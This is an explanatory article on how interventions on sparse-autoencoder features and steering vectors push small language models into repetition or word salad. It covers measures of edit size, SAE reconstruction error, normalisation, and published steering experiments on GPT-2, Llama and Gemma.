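# Why small changes to sparse features can make small language models incoherent

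## How a model writes text and how one sparse feature is changed

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using a great many learned numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One standard test is an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the model while it is producing text and reads the result. If strengthening whatever seems to represent anger makes the text angry, that is some evidence that it does represent anger. In small models, this test often fails because the model repeats one phrase endlessly or its words stop forming sentences.

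Magee (2026), in *Does GPT-2 have a fear direction*, observed this in GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Magee wrote 40 pairs of prompts that differed in how frightening the situation was (such as the edge of a rooftop and the edge of a meadow), then used the difference between the model's average internal states on the frightening and calm prompts as a candidate "fear direction". Magee then gave the model a question about whether to admit to reading a roommate's private messages, and added the direction at layer 7 at varying strengths. At strength 5, the continuation stayed on topic but drifted into an invented story of romantic betrayal. At 10, the model repeated "I was so confused", and at 15 it repeated "I was so angry". Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent immediately.

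Magee notes that this is one enthusiast's experiment with one model and one prompt. The direction also came from averaging, whereas work on sparse features takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split a model's internal state into parts. But both methods add a vector to the internal state, and both raise the same question about the output. The model may have written "I was so angry" because the direction carries something like anger, or because that is the stock phrase a damaged model happens to produce. Magee could not tell which.

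### One step of generation

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. For each token in the prompt, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers and adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every layer adds its output. The value of this vector at a given layer is called an activation.

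Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write out what a layer does. With h for the residual stream, the update has two halves:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Attention lets each token's vector take in information from the vectors of the tokens before it. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Norm stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before either part receives it. Both parts only add to h, so a vector inserted at layer 7 is still in the sum at the last layer unless a later layer adds its opposite. The sum also contains everything the layers in between computed in response to that vector.

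GPT-2 Small has 12 such layers. After the last one the model normalises the final vector and compares it with a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, the model's score for that token as the next one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If y(z) is the logit of token z, then

p(z) = exp(y(z)) / Σₖ exp(y(k)),

where the sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep it small, that only three tokens were possible and that their logits were 5, 4 and 1. Their probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. Raise the middle logit by 2 and its token goes from 27 per cent to 73. The exponential makes moderate shifts in the scores matter a good deal, at least when the leading candidates were close to begin with.

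The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which are usually computed after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. It appends the token to the text and repeats the procedure. The model processes its own tokens exactly as it processes the prompt, so an odd draw becomes part of the context for every later one.

This feedback can produce loops even without an intervention. *A black box made less opaque (part 2)*, a write-up of exploratory experiments on GPT-2 Small, reports that the unmodified model continued the prompt "2+2" with "+2+2+2+2+2" and produced a similar loop in words for "two plus two". A loop from GPT-2 Small is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that an intervention had an effect.

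### What a sparse feature is

The 768 numbers in an activation do not have 768 separate meanings. Models appear to store many more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in the same space, and an SAE is an attempt to pull these apart. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) gives the usual equations. For an activation x,

f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

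x̂ = b′ + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + fₙ(x) dₙ

The first line is the encoder. It computes a strength for each of n features, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, so on any given token most strengths are exactly zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature i has a fixed decoder direction dᵢ. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength on this token, then adds the results and a constant bias vector b′ to get the reconstruction x̂. A sparse feature is one of these n learned features. The SAE in *A black box made less opaque* has 24,576 of them, or 32 for every dimension of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

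The reconstruction is never perfect. What it misses is the error ε, so that x = x̂ + ε exactly. Training pushes this error down while also charging the SAE for the features that it uses. In the common version the quantity to be minimised is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x)),

with λ setting how much accuracy the SAE should give up for a shorter list of active features. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) reports training an SAE for GPT-2 Small in this way on 300 million tokens of web text, with λ at 0.00008; 28 per cent of the features ended up dead, meaning that they practically never became active. Other SAEs do without the charge and simply keep the largest strengths. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep an average of 20 features per token out of about 16,000.

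This objective rewards an SAE for describing the activations that arise when the model processes ordinary text, and doesn't take into account what the model goes on to write. Two sets of directions that described those activations equally well would get the same score, even if pushing along one set wrecked the output and pushing along the other did not. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether dᵢ is a good direction to push along and what the feature means. People usually label a feature from the passages on which it is strongest, but *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that this can mislead.

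### Removing, fixing and adding

Researchers change a feature in three main ways. They can remove it (ablation), fix its strength at a chosen value (clamping), or add a multiple of its decoder direction regardless of its current strength (steering). The table gives the new activation for each method and the resulting change on two tokens, one where the feature has strength 3 and one where it has strength 0.

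| Intervention | New activation | Change if strength is 3 | Change if strength is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ | −3 dᵢ | none |
| Fixing at 10 | x + (10 − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ | +7 dᵢ | +10 dᵢ |
| Adding with α = 10 | x + 10 dᵢ | +10 dᵢ | +10 dᵢ |

Removing a feature means fixing it at zero. This has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive, which is most tokens for a sparse feature, so a removal experiment needs text on which the feature is active. Adding a feature's direction shifts the activation by the same amount at every token where it is applied. It does not require the encoder, which is why Magee could use a direction that did not come from an SAE.

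These formulas change only one feature's contribution to x, so they preserve the error ε. Some implementations instead edit the list of strengths, run the decoder, and pass the resulting reconstruction to the next layer in place of x, which discards ε. If the text then degrades, the missing error may cause part of the damage, so the fair comparison is with a run that uses the reconstruction with no feature edited.

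"Clamping" has two meanings in these papers. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it means setting a feature's value by hand in the sparse vector. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, it means keeping the steered strengths between 0 and 40. The stated purpose of that range is to prevent degenerate output, so the risk of broken text influenced the method even in models much larger than GPT-2.

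The steering strength α multiplies dᵢ, so how far the activation moves also depends on the length of dᵢ, which varies between SAEs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen first rescale every decoder direction to length 1, so that the coefficient equals the length of the added vector. Even then, strengths don't transfer between models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) rescales in the same way and uses strengths of 8 to 14 for a Llama model but 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. A strength is hard to interpret without comparing the added vector with the activation it is added to, so Magee's strength of 10 may not be comparable to a strength of 10 in another model.

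Most people find a workable strength by trial and error. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tried eight strengths between 1 and 100 and settled on 10 in either direction, as a compromise between producing a visible effect and staying close to the model's normal activations.

### Which tokens, and for how long

The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and then one new token per step. Software normally stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model can use them through attention for later tokens without recomputing them. An intervention on a prompt token can therefore affect every later token, including those generated after the prompt ends.

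Papers vary a lot in which token positions they change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the vector at every position of the prompt, including the formatting tokens that a chat model expects, and at every generated token. The radiology work does much the same. Taimeskhanov and colleagues change every position of the prompt and mention changing only its last token as an alternative. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds 5 dᵢ only during generation. *Compositional Literary Primitives* adds the vector to the last token during generation. This is nearly the same as steering every generated token, because the newest token is always the last and its stored results keep the change.

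With a prompt of 20 tokens and a continuation of 100, steering every position adds the vector about 120 times, steering only the prompt adds it 20 times, and steering only the prompt's last token adds it once. All three could be reported with the same α. Steering only the generated tokens also leaves the model a clean representation of the prompt, while steering every position leaves none from the altered layer upward. Two results at the same α may therefore differ solely because different positions were steered, so a report that gives α without the positions is incomplete.

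Researchers mostly make the change at a single layer near the middle, such as layer 6 of 12 in *From Black Box to Controller*'s main GPT-2 experiments, so about half of the network still processes the altered vector before the logits are computed. Most change the residual stream, but *A Coin Flip Per Token* works on the feed-forward part of one layer.

### Which models count as small

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) calls GPT-2, Gemma-3 1B and Gemma-2 2B small, so "small" can reasonably mean from about a hundred million to a few billion parameters (the learned numbers). GPT-2 Small, at the lower end, has 124 million parameters, 12 layers and 768 dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues use two models: Pythia-160m, which also has 768 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters and 2,304 dimensions. The upper limit varies between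 papers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among small models, while *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* uses Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size with 42 layers, as the large model in a comparison with GPT-2 Small.

Researchers use small models mainly because they need little compute and already have trained SAEs. *From Black Box to Controller* trains its own SAE for GPT-2 Small, but for Gemma-2-2B it uses one from Gemma Scope, a published collection. Similar collections exist for Llama and Qwen models. Bhalla and colleagues chose their models, layers and settings to match SAEs already on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen worked on a laptop, sampling 4,000 completions each from the Qwen and Gemma models but only 2,000 from Llama to keep the run under ten hours. *A black box made less opaque* uses GPT-2 Small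 for practicality and easy replication, and reports low confidence that the findings carry over to more modern models.

So these models were chosen for convenience, and they differ in more than size. GPT-2 Small is the smallest and oldest of them and has had no training to follow instructions, while the Qwen and Gemma models that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steer are recent and instruction-trained. If GPT-2's text becomes incoherent sooner than theirs, size is only one possible explanation.

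## When a change to one feature is small

An SAE for GPT-2 Small can have 24,576 features, but changing just one of them normally changes all 768 coordinates of the activation the model works with, because the feature's decoder direction is normally nonzero in every coordinate. If the direction has length 1, a typical coordinate is about 1/√768, or 0.036. Adding the direction with α = 10 then moves a typical coordinate of the activation by about 0.36.

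Most of those features are also inactive on any given token. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues use have about 20 active features per token, so switching on one more increases the number of active features by about 5%.

The edit doesn't leave the other features alone either, because 24,576 directions in 768 dimensions must overlap. Suppose a researcher adds α dᵢ and runs the encoder again. With wⱼ for row j of the encoder matrix W, the strength of any other feature j becomes

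fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · x + bⱼ + α wⱼ · dᵢ).

The input to feature j's ReLU changes whenever wⱼ · dᵢ is not zero. ReLU still outputs zero as long as that input stays negative, but as α grows, more features that were inactive become active.

### Four measures of size

Papers most often report the raw coefficient α, which equals the length of the added vector only if the decoder direction has length 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe how to rescale every direction to length 1 after training without changing any reconstruction, by dividing each direction by its length and multiplying the feature's strength by that length.

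Another option is to divide α by the largest strength the feature reaches on ordinary text. A multiple of 1 means the feature is as strong as it gets on such text. This is useful for judging whether a strength is unusual for that feature, but it doesn't show how much of the activation the feature makes up. A feature that is always weak can go to ten times its maximum and still add little to the activation.

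Relative size does show this. For an added vector v = α dᵢ and an activation x,

r = ‖v‖ / ‖x‖.

At r = 0.1 the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation, and at r = 1 the two are equally long.

The angle between the old activation and the new one matters because each layer normalises the activation before using it, which removes most information about length. Adding 0.5x to x gives r = 0.5, but the next layer's attention receives practically the same input as before. If φ is the angle between v and x, the activation turns through an angle θ given by

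tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ).

When v is perpendicular to x, this reduces to θ = arctan(r). An r of 0.1 then turns the activation by 5.7 degrees, an r of 0.5 by 26.6 degrees and an r of 1 by 45 degrees. This formula is a good approximation for a random vector, since two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. It is less accurate for a feature that is already active, because the feature's direction is part of x.

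Relative size and angle are the best of the four measures for comparing experiments, but they don't predict the effect by themselves because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others.

### Why a coefficient does not carry over

Activations get longer as they pass through a model. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) measured this in several models and found growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers the length increases almost fivefold, so a coefficient that gives r = 0.5 at layer 5 gives only about 0.1 at layer 41. GPT-2 Small's activations grow faster than exponentially, while those of some other models shrink over some layers. The post's preferred explanation is that normalisation makes old information hard for a layer to cancel exactly, but easier to outweigh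 by writing new information at a larger scale.

If no later layer amplifies an added vector, its share of the residual stream falls as other contributions accumulate. A reported value of r therefore needs to specify the layer. r can also vary between tokens at the same layer. For example, the activation at the marker that opens a text in GPT-2 XL grows enormously in the first layers, so the same vector is much smaller relative to the activation at that token.

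Feature strengths also rise with depth. On a set of short sample texts, the strongest features in GPT-2 Small were roughly two to three times as strong at layer 11 as at layer 6. The comparison is loose because the features differ between layers, but a strength that is extreme at layer 6 could be ordinary at layer 11.

The size of a change also depends on how activations were scaled for SAE training. Anthropic multiplies all activations by a constant before training so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 27.7 for a 768-dimensional model. If the model's unscaled activations had an average length of 80, a strength of 5 in the SAE's units would be a vector of length 14.4 in the model. Adding a vector of length 5 instead would apply about a third of the intended change.

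Different models can differ in all of these ways at once. *Compositional Literary Primitives* uses very different strengths for Llama and Gemma, but they could be similar relative to the length of each model's activations, if Gemma's activations are longer by a similar factor.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) describes the most detailed public search for a workable strength. Louapre wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the bridge whatever the topic. Louapre instead used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where layer 15 of 32 had one clear feature for the Eiffel Tower. The largest recorded strength of that feature was 4.77.

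In manual trials, the same strength had different effects on different prompts. When asked who it was, the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8, and at 11 it gave a fluent answer that mentioned the tower.

Louapre then ran a systematic search on 50 prompts, with strengths from 0 to about 14 and answers of up to 256 tokens. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. Louapre combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so an incoherent answer scored zero even if it mentioned the tower. Louapre also counted repeated three-word sequences as a separate measure.

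Below a strength of 5, the model's behavior barely changed. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly at around 7 to 9. At higher strengths, it mentioned the tower less because its output had become strings such as "E E E E". The best strength was 8.5.

The length of an activation in this model is roughly equal to its layer number, so a typical activation at layer 15 has a length of about 15. The strength conversions in the table are based on this length and on the assumption that the added vector is at right angles to the activation.

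| Strength | Result | Multiple of natural maximum | Relative size r | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | Little or no visible effect | 1.0 | 0.32 | 17.6° |
| 8.5 | Best combined score | 1.8 | 0.57 | 29.5° |
| 11 | Gibberish on one prompt, fluent on another | 2.3 | 0.73 | 36.3° |
| 20 | Almost always gibberish | 4.2 | 1.33 | 53.1° |

This model became incoherent when the added vector was more than half as long as the activation. That is a large change, even though it involved only one feature, at about twice its natural maximum strength.

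Even the best steering strength, 8.5, did not work well. On 400 further prompts, it scored 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Instructing the model to mention the tower instead gave a fluency score of 1.55. The harmonic means were 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for the instruction. Louapre warns that the scores were very noisy, so the optimum of 8.5 is approximate.

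Some variations helped a little. Setting the feature's strength to a fixed value instead of adding to it produced more mentions of the tower without reducing fluency, although AxBench, an earlier benchmark on Gemma models, had found this less effective. Lowering the temperature and penalizing repeated tokens together made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers was only marginally better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant.

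The study covers one concept in one model, so it is unclear how far the narrow range generalises. Louapre notes that Anthropic reported strengths of 5 to 10 times a feature's natural maximum for Claude 3 Sonnet. In Louapre's model, that would be about 25 to 50, well into the range that produces gibberish. This difference may arise because the natural maximum is a smaller part of the activation in Claude. If it were 5 per cent of the activation's length, ten times the maximum would give r = 0.5, close to Louapre's optimum. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the activations are not public. In separate tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a range of strengths that was usable for all 29 features it tried. But it judged damage by accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions, and a model could do well on those and still write worse.

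### The second change: reconstruction error

A researcher who passes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation can make a much larger change than intended, because the error ε goes missing. With an edit v on top, the next layer receives

x̂ + v = x + v − ε.

The model therefore undergoes two changes, v and the error ε, but only v appears in the description of the experiment. Suppose v has a relative size of 0.1 and ε has a relative size of 0.3. If they are at right angles, their combined size is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, only slightly more than the error alone.

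Errors of this size are realistic. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measures the error in GPT-2 Small with the same ratio as r, the error's length divided by the activation's length. Anthropic gives normalised squared errors of 0.095, 0.163 and 0.255 for three SAEs trained on the residual stream of a small four-layer model. If these are normalised by the activation's squared length, their square roots give relative sizes of about 0.31, 0.40 and 0.50. The sparsest SAE, which uses about nine features per token, has the largest error.

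The effect on prediction is easiest to see in the loss, the average of −log p for the token that actually came next. When researchers inserted an SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 XL without editing any feature, the loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. This means the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token fell from about 5.6 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. The researchers also described this as recovering about 97.5 per cent of the loss, which sounds better because the baseline is a model with all its activations at that layer set to zero, whose loss is above 10. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a comparison in which reconstruction error degraded a model about as much as cutting its training compute to 10 per cent. It also says that nobody has adequately measured what these errors do to generated text, so it isn't known how often they cause the incoherence that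 people attribute to a feature.

### Gurnee's comparison with random vectors

In GPT-2 Small, an SAE's reconstruction error changes the model's predictions more than a random vector of the same length does, which suggests that the error isn't just noise. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this on 2 million tokens of text by replacing each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Gurnee then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In every layer, the divergence was about 2 to 4.5 times larger with the reconstruction than with the random point.

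Gurnee suspected that the SAE's errors might be similar across tokens and so build up, while random errors would cancel. To test this, Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, and the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random vector. Correcting for the SAE's tendency to produce vectors that are too short did not remove the gap either. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random vector, but others did far more.

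The choice of random vectors explains much of this result. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Gurnee's random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, so much of their length lay along directions that matter little to the model. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) generated artificial activations with the same mean and pattern of variation as real ones, and used the difference between two of them as the random vector. At layer 6 these vectors had nearly the same effect as the SAE's errors. At other layers the match was generally closer than before but uneven, and the paper does not explain the unevenness. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes the effect as disappearing, which slightly overstates these results.

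The better comparison helps explain the error, but the error is just as disruptive, because substituting the reconstruction still moves the activation along directions that matter to the model. The error is also far from random. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector, and over 90 per cent of the variation in its length, from the activation by a linear formula. The passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did, so training a bigger SAE won't necessarily help with the passages where the error is worst.

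Distance in activation space is also an imperfect guide to how much the output changes. Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of its activations. These SAEs had much larger reconstruction errors than ordinary ones, yet the output distributions were similar.

### Adding the error back

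The remedy is simple. Before making the edit, the researcher computes ε = x − x̂ and stores it. After editing the feature and running the decoder, the researcher adds ε to the result. If the feature's strength goes from fᵢ to g, the next layer receives

x̂ + (g − fᵢ) dᵢ + ε = x + (g − fᵢ) dᵢ.

The error cancels, leaving only the intended change. Setting g = fᵢ also tests the code, because the activation should then be unchanged and the model should give the same logits as without the SAE, apart from rounding. The researcher has to recompute ε for every token, because each one has its own activation. Adding α dᵢ directly to x needs no such correction.

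The stored error, ε, can still contain part of the concept under study. If an SAE has captured only some of what a model represents about anger, removing the anger feature leaves the rest in ε. Anthropic makes a related point about *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which adds the error back and treats it as a separate component. This makes the account of the model complete, but the error is high-dimensional and hard to interpret, and an SAE with no features would also give a "complete" account.

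### A small edit at every token

With the error restored, we can reasonably call a change small if its r is small at the layer where it enters. A change with r = 0.1 is clearly small at a single token, but less clearly so when a researcher repeats it at all 120 tokens of a prompt and its continuation.

Attention is the reason for doubt. It gives each token a weighted average of information from itself and earlier tokens, with weights aⱼ that add up to 1. Leaving aside normalisation and any change in the weights, adding the same v everywhere gives

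Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ + v) = Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ + v.

Averaging doesn't reduce a shift that is the same at every token. With equal weights on 100 tokens, unrelated random shifts of the same length would mostly cancel, leaving an average shift about a tenth as long. A shift at only one token would shrink to a hundredth of its length. In Gurnee's experiments, too, every kind of substitution had a smaller effect at one token than at all of them.

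Repeating the change at many positions also makes the model's activations less like those produced by ordinary text. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature is active on 0.007 per cent of tokens, or about one in 14,000, while the steering code adds its direction at every position. A strength of 4.77 is natural on one token of "Eiffel", but ordinary text wouldn't sustain it for several hundred tokens in a row. A large change at a single position can still leave the output coherent. In GPT-2 XL, researchers added an anger feature at one token of a short prompt, at just over 30 times its strength on the word "Anger", and the first few continuations looked coherent. This result can't be compared directly with Louapre's because the model and feature are different, but any report of r clearly needs to include the number of positions changed.

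### Removing a strong feature

Removing a feature moves the activation by the feature's full contribution, fᵢ dᵢ, which can be a large part of x if the feature is naturally strong. By most descriptions the change still looks modest, because the researcher adds nothing and the feature ends at zero, its usual value.

The direction of the change also matters. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey removed or doubled active features in a four-layer model. Both changes have the same length, and so the same r, but removal increased the model's loss much more. Anthropic presents the experiment as preliminary. Lee and Heimersheim similarly found that, in GPT-2 Small, vectors that partly subtracted the original activation changed the output more than vectors of equal length that did not.

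Geometry may account for some of this difference. An active feature's contribution usually points partly along the activation x. If the contribution is half as long as x and lies at 60 degrees to it, doubling the feature makes the activation 32 per cent longer and turns it by 19 degrees, while removing the feature makes the activation 13 per cent shorter and turns it by 30 degrees. Normalisation then scales the shortened vector back up, which enlarges its remaining components. Both changes have the same r, so the angle is also worth reporting for removals.

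Single coordinates of the activation are an extreme example. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language model internals* describes a few coordinates in GPT-2 Small whose values are far larger than the rest, across layers and tokens. Setting them to zero has a large effect on the loss, though Conjecture could not identify the mechanism. This edit changes only a few of the activation's 768 numbers, but those numbers contribute far more than their share of its length, so the edit can be large relative to the whole activation.

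## How a shifted activation turns into incoherent text

An added vector affects the text only by changing the probabilities of the next token. Each sampled token then becomes part of the context, where it can disrupt later predictions even if the intervention stops. Both effects probably contribute to incoherent text.

### Repetition, word salad and off-topic text

*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token repetition, where a word or short phrase recurs, from paragraph repetition, where a whole passage starts again. "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack", which resembles the paper's test prompts, is token repetition. The repeated unit can also vary slightly. After one intervention by Bhalla and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B wrote page headings numbered 12 to 21 with no text between them.

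In word salad, the words don't form sentences. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give "sorrow tears cold roses gold laughter child smile" as an example from Gemma 3 1B, which they had steered towards evil. In a less extreme case, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features at once in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and its recipes and tyre-changing instructions kept their sentence structure but had placeholders instead of content. The same intervention made the model get stuck in a loop when explaining a car engine, so the form of the damage depends on the prompt as well as the vector.

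Only repetition and word salad count as incoherent, so fluent text on the wrong topic does not. When Bhalla and colleagues strengthened a medical feature from an ordinary SAE, the model produced what reads like a physics abstract, about "the effects of a magnetic field" on electrons. The feature's label may have been wrong, or the change may have been too weak to matter, but the text was still fluent.

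### A simplified model of steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues presented the first theoretical analysis of steering strength at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. A full transformer is too complicated to solve, so they began with a much simpler model.

The model analysed by Taimeskhanov and colleagues has a vocabulary divided into separate groups of tokens, one for each concept. In their example, the groups are lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Every context contains tokens from a single group, and a token is more likely after a context from its own group than after one from another group. For instance, "e" is more likely after "languag" than after "LANGUAG". The model has no attention, layers or normalisation. It stores a vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's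 probabilities match the data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed list of words.

The steering vector v is a difference of means, built like Magee's fear direction from two sets of contexts, one with the target concept and one without. Because the logits are a linear function of h, adding αv raises the logit of token z by αM(z). Here M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the first set of contexts minus its average in the second. The new probability is

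p_α(z) = p(z) exp(α M(z)) / Σₖ p(k) exp(α M(k)).

Suppose the three possible tokens, A, B and C, have logits of 3, 2 and 0, and each unit of α adds 0, 1 and 2 to those logits, respectively.

| α | Logits | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3, 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
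| 4 | 3, 6, 8 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

B becomes more likely at first, peaks at about 0.45 when α is 1.5, and then becomes less likely even though its logit is still rising. This happens because C's logit rises faster. In general, the slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) (M(z) − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses it afterwards. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so the average rises and overtakes one token after another. Most tokens therefore rise and then fall. The tokens with the highest M never stop rising, and in the end they hold all the probability.

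Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. This leaves a range of α in which many words related to the concept are likely and no single word dominates. Text generated in that range could express the concept and still be varied enough to read well. Each peak's position depends on the context, which may explain why Louapre's Eiffel Tower model produced gibberish on one prompt and a fluent answer on another at the same strength.

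The total probability of the target concept keeps rising along an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. A researcher who only counts words related to the concept could therefore think steering is steadily improving while the text collapses into a few of those words. Louapre's count of tower mentions fell at high strengths only because strings like "E E E E" don't mention the tower.

### The cost of a small push

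For α near zero, the simplified model's loss rises by approximately

½ V α²,

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the unsteered model would have produced, averaged over contexts. The loss has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum, where a curve is flat. In the three-token example, V is about 0.29. An α of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.0015 and an α of 0.2 raises it by 0.006, so doubling the strength makes the damage four times as large. A direction that raised every logit equally would have V = 0 and do no damage.

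Assuming perfect training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall. A real model isn't exactly at its minimum loss, so a small push in some directions could in principle reduce it.

### What normalisation does to the original content

The simplified model leaves out normalisation, which matters a lot at high strengths. A common version, RMSNorm, rescales every activation to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, so anything added to an activation shrinks the contribution of what was already there.

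Suppose the added vector is at right angles to the activation and has relative size r. Their sum is √(1 + r²) times as long as the original activation, so normalisation shrinks the original content to

1/√(1 + r²)

of its former size. At r = 0.1 this is 0.995, so almost nothing is lost. At r = 0.5 it is 0.89, and at r = 2 it is 0.45. The added vector's own size after normalisation is r/√(1 + r²) on the same scale, which is 0.45 at r = 0.5 and 0.89 at r = 2.

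If the vector has relative size r at the final normalisation, the original logits shrink by the same factor. For example, if the original logits are again 3, 2 and 0 and the added direction doesn't favour any of the three tokens, then at r = 2 the logits become 1.34, 0.89 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 to 0.53, 0.34 and 0.14, so the least likely token becomes almost four times as likely. Raising the temperature from 1 to about 2.2 would have the same effect. Most of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are wrong in any given place, so this flattening could produce word salad even if the direction had no meaning. A direction that strongly favours a few tokens would be more likely to produce repetition.

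This calculation ignores how later layers respond to the vector, which could either reduce the effect or increase it. For very large α, though, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that later layers can't compensate. Each layer receives a normalised input, so there is a limit to how much it can add, while αv has no limit. The logits therefore approach those that the model would compute from v alone:

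y(α) → W Norm(v).

At this extreme, the prompt no longer has any influence. A request for a soup recipe and a question about car engines would lead to the same next-token probabilities. If the researcher also steers every generated token, each step uses those same probabilities. They can then produce word salad if the software samples tokens at random, or endless repetition of one token if it always chooses the most likely one.

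### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models. The smallest was a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, from 0.12 to 1.5 billion parameters, and seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters.

They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, lying and medicine. For each concept, they used Gemma 3 12B to write 500 passages that showed it. The comparison set was either 500 passages showing the opposite concept or 500 that the model under test had generated from an empty prompt. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. In the main experiments, they added this vector in a middle layer at every position of the prompt.

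Most of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 rose and then fell in probability as the strength increased, while a few rose throughout. Many were clearly related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy. The pattern also appeared with only 10 passages in each set. In early layers, the most likely tokens were less often related to the concept.

The simplified model was less successful at predicting which tokens would become most probable. It predicts the tokens with the highest M, but this was right only when the researchers steered the last layer. When they steered a middle layer, the later layers still had to process the added vector, and the simplified model leaves out this processing.

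Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. In every model, the loss rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction and levelled off at large α, as expected if the output stops depending on the input. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

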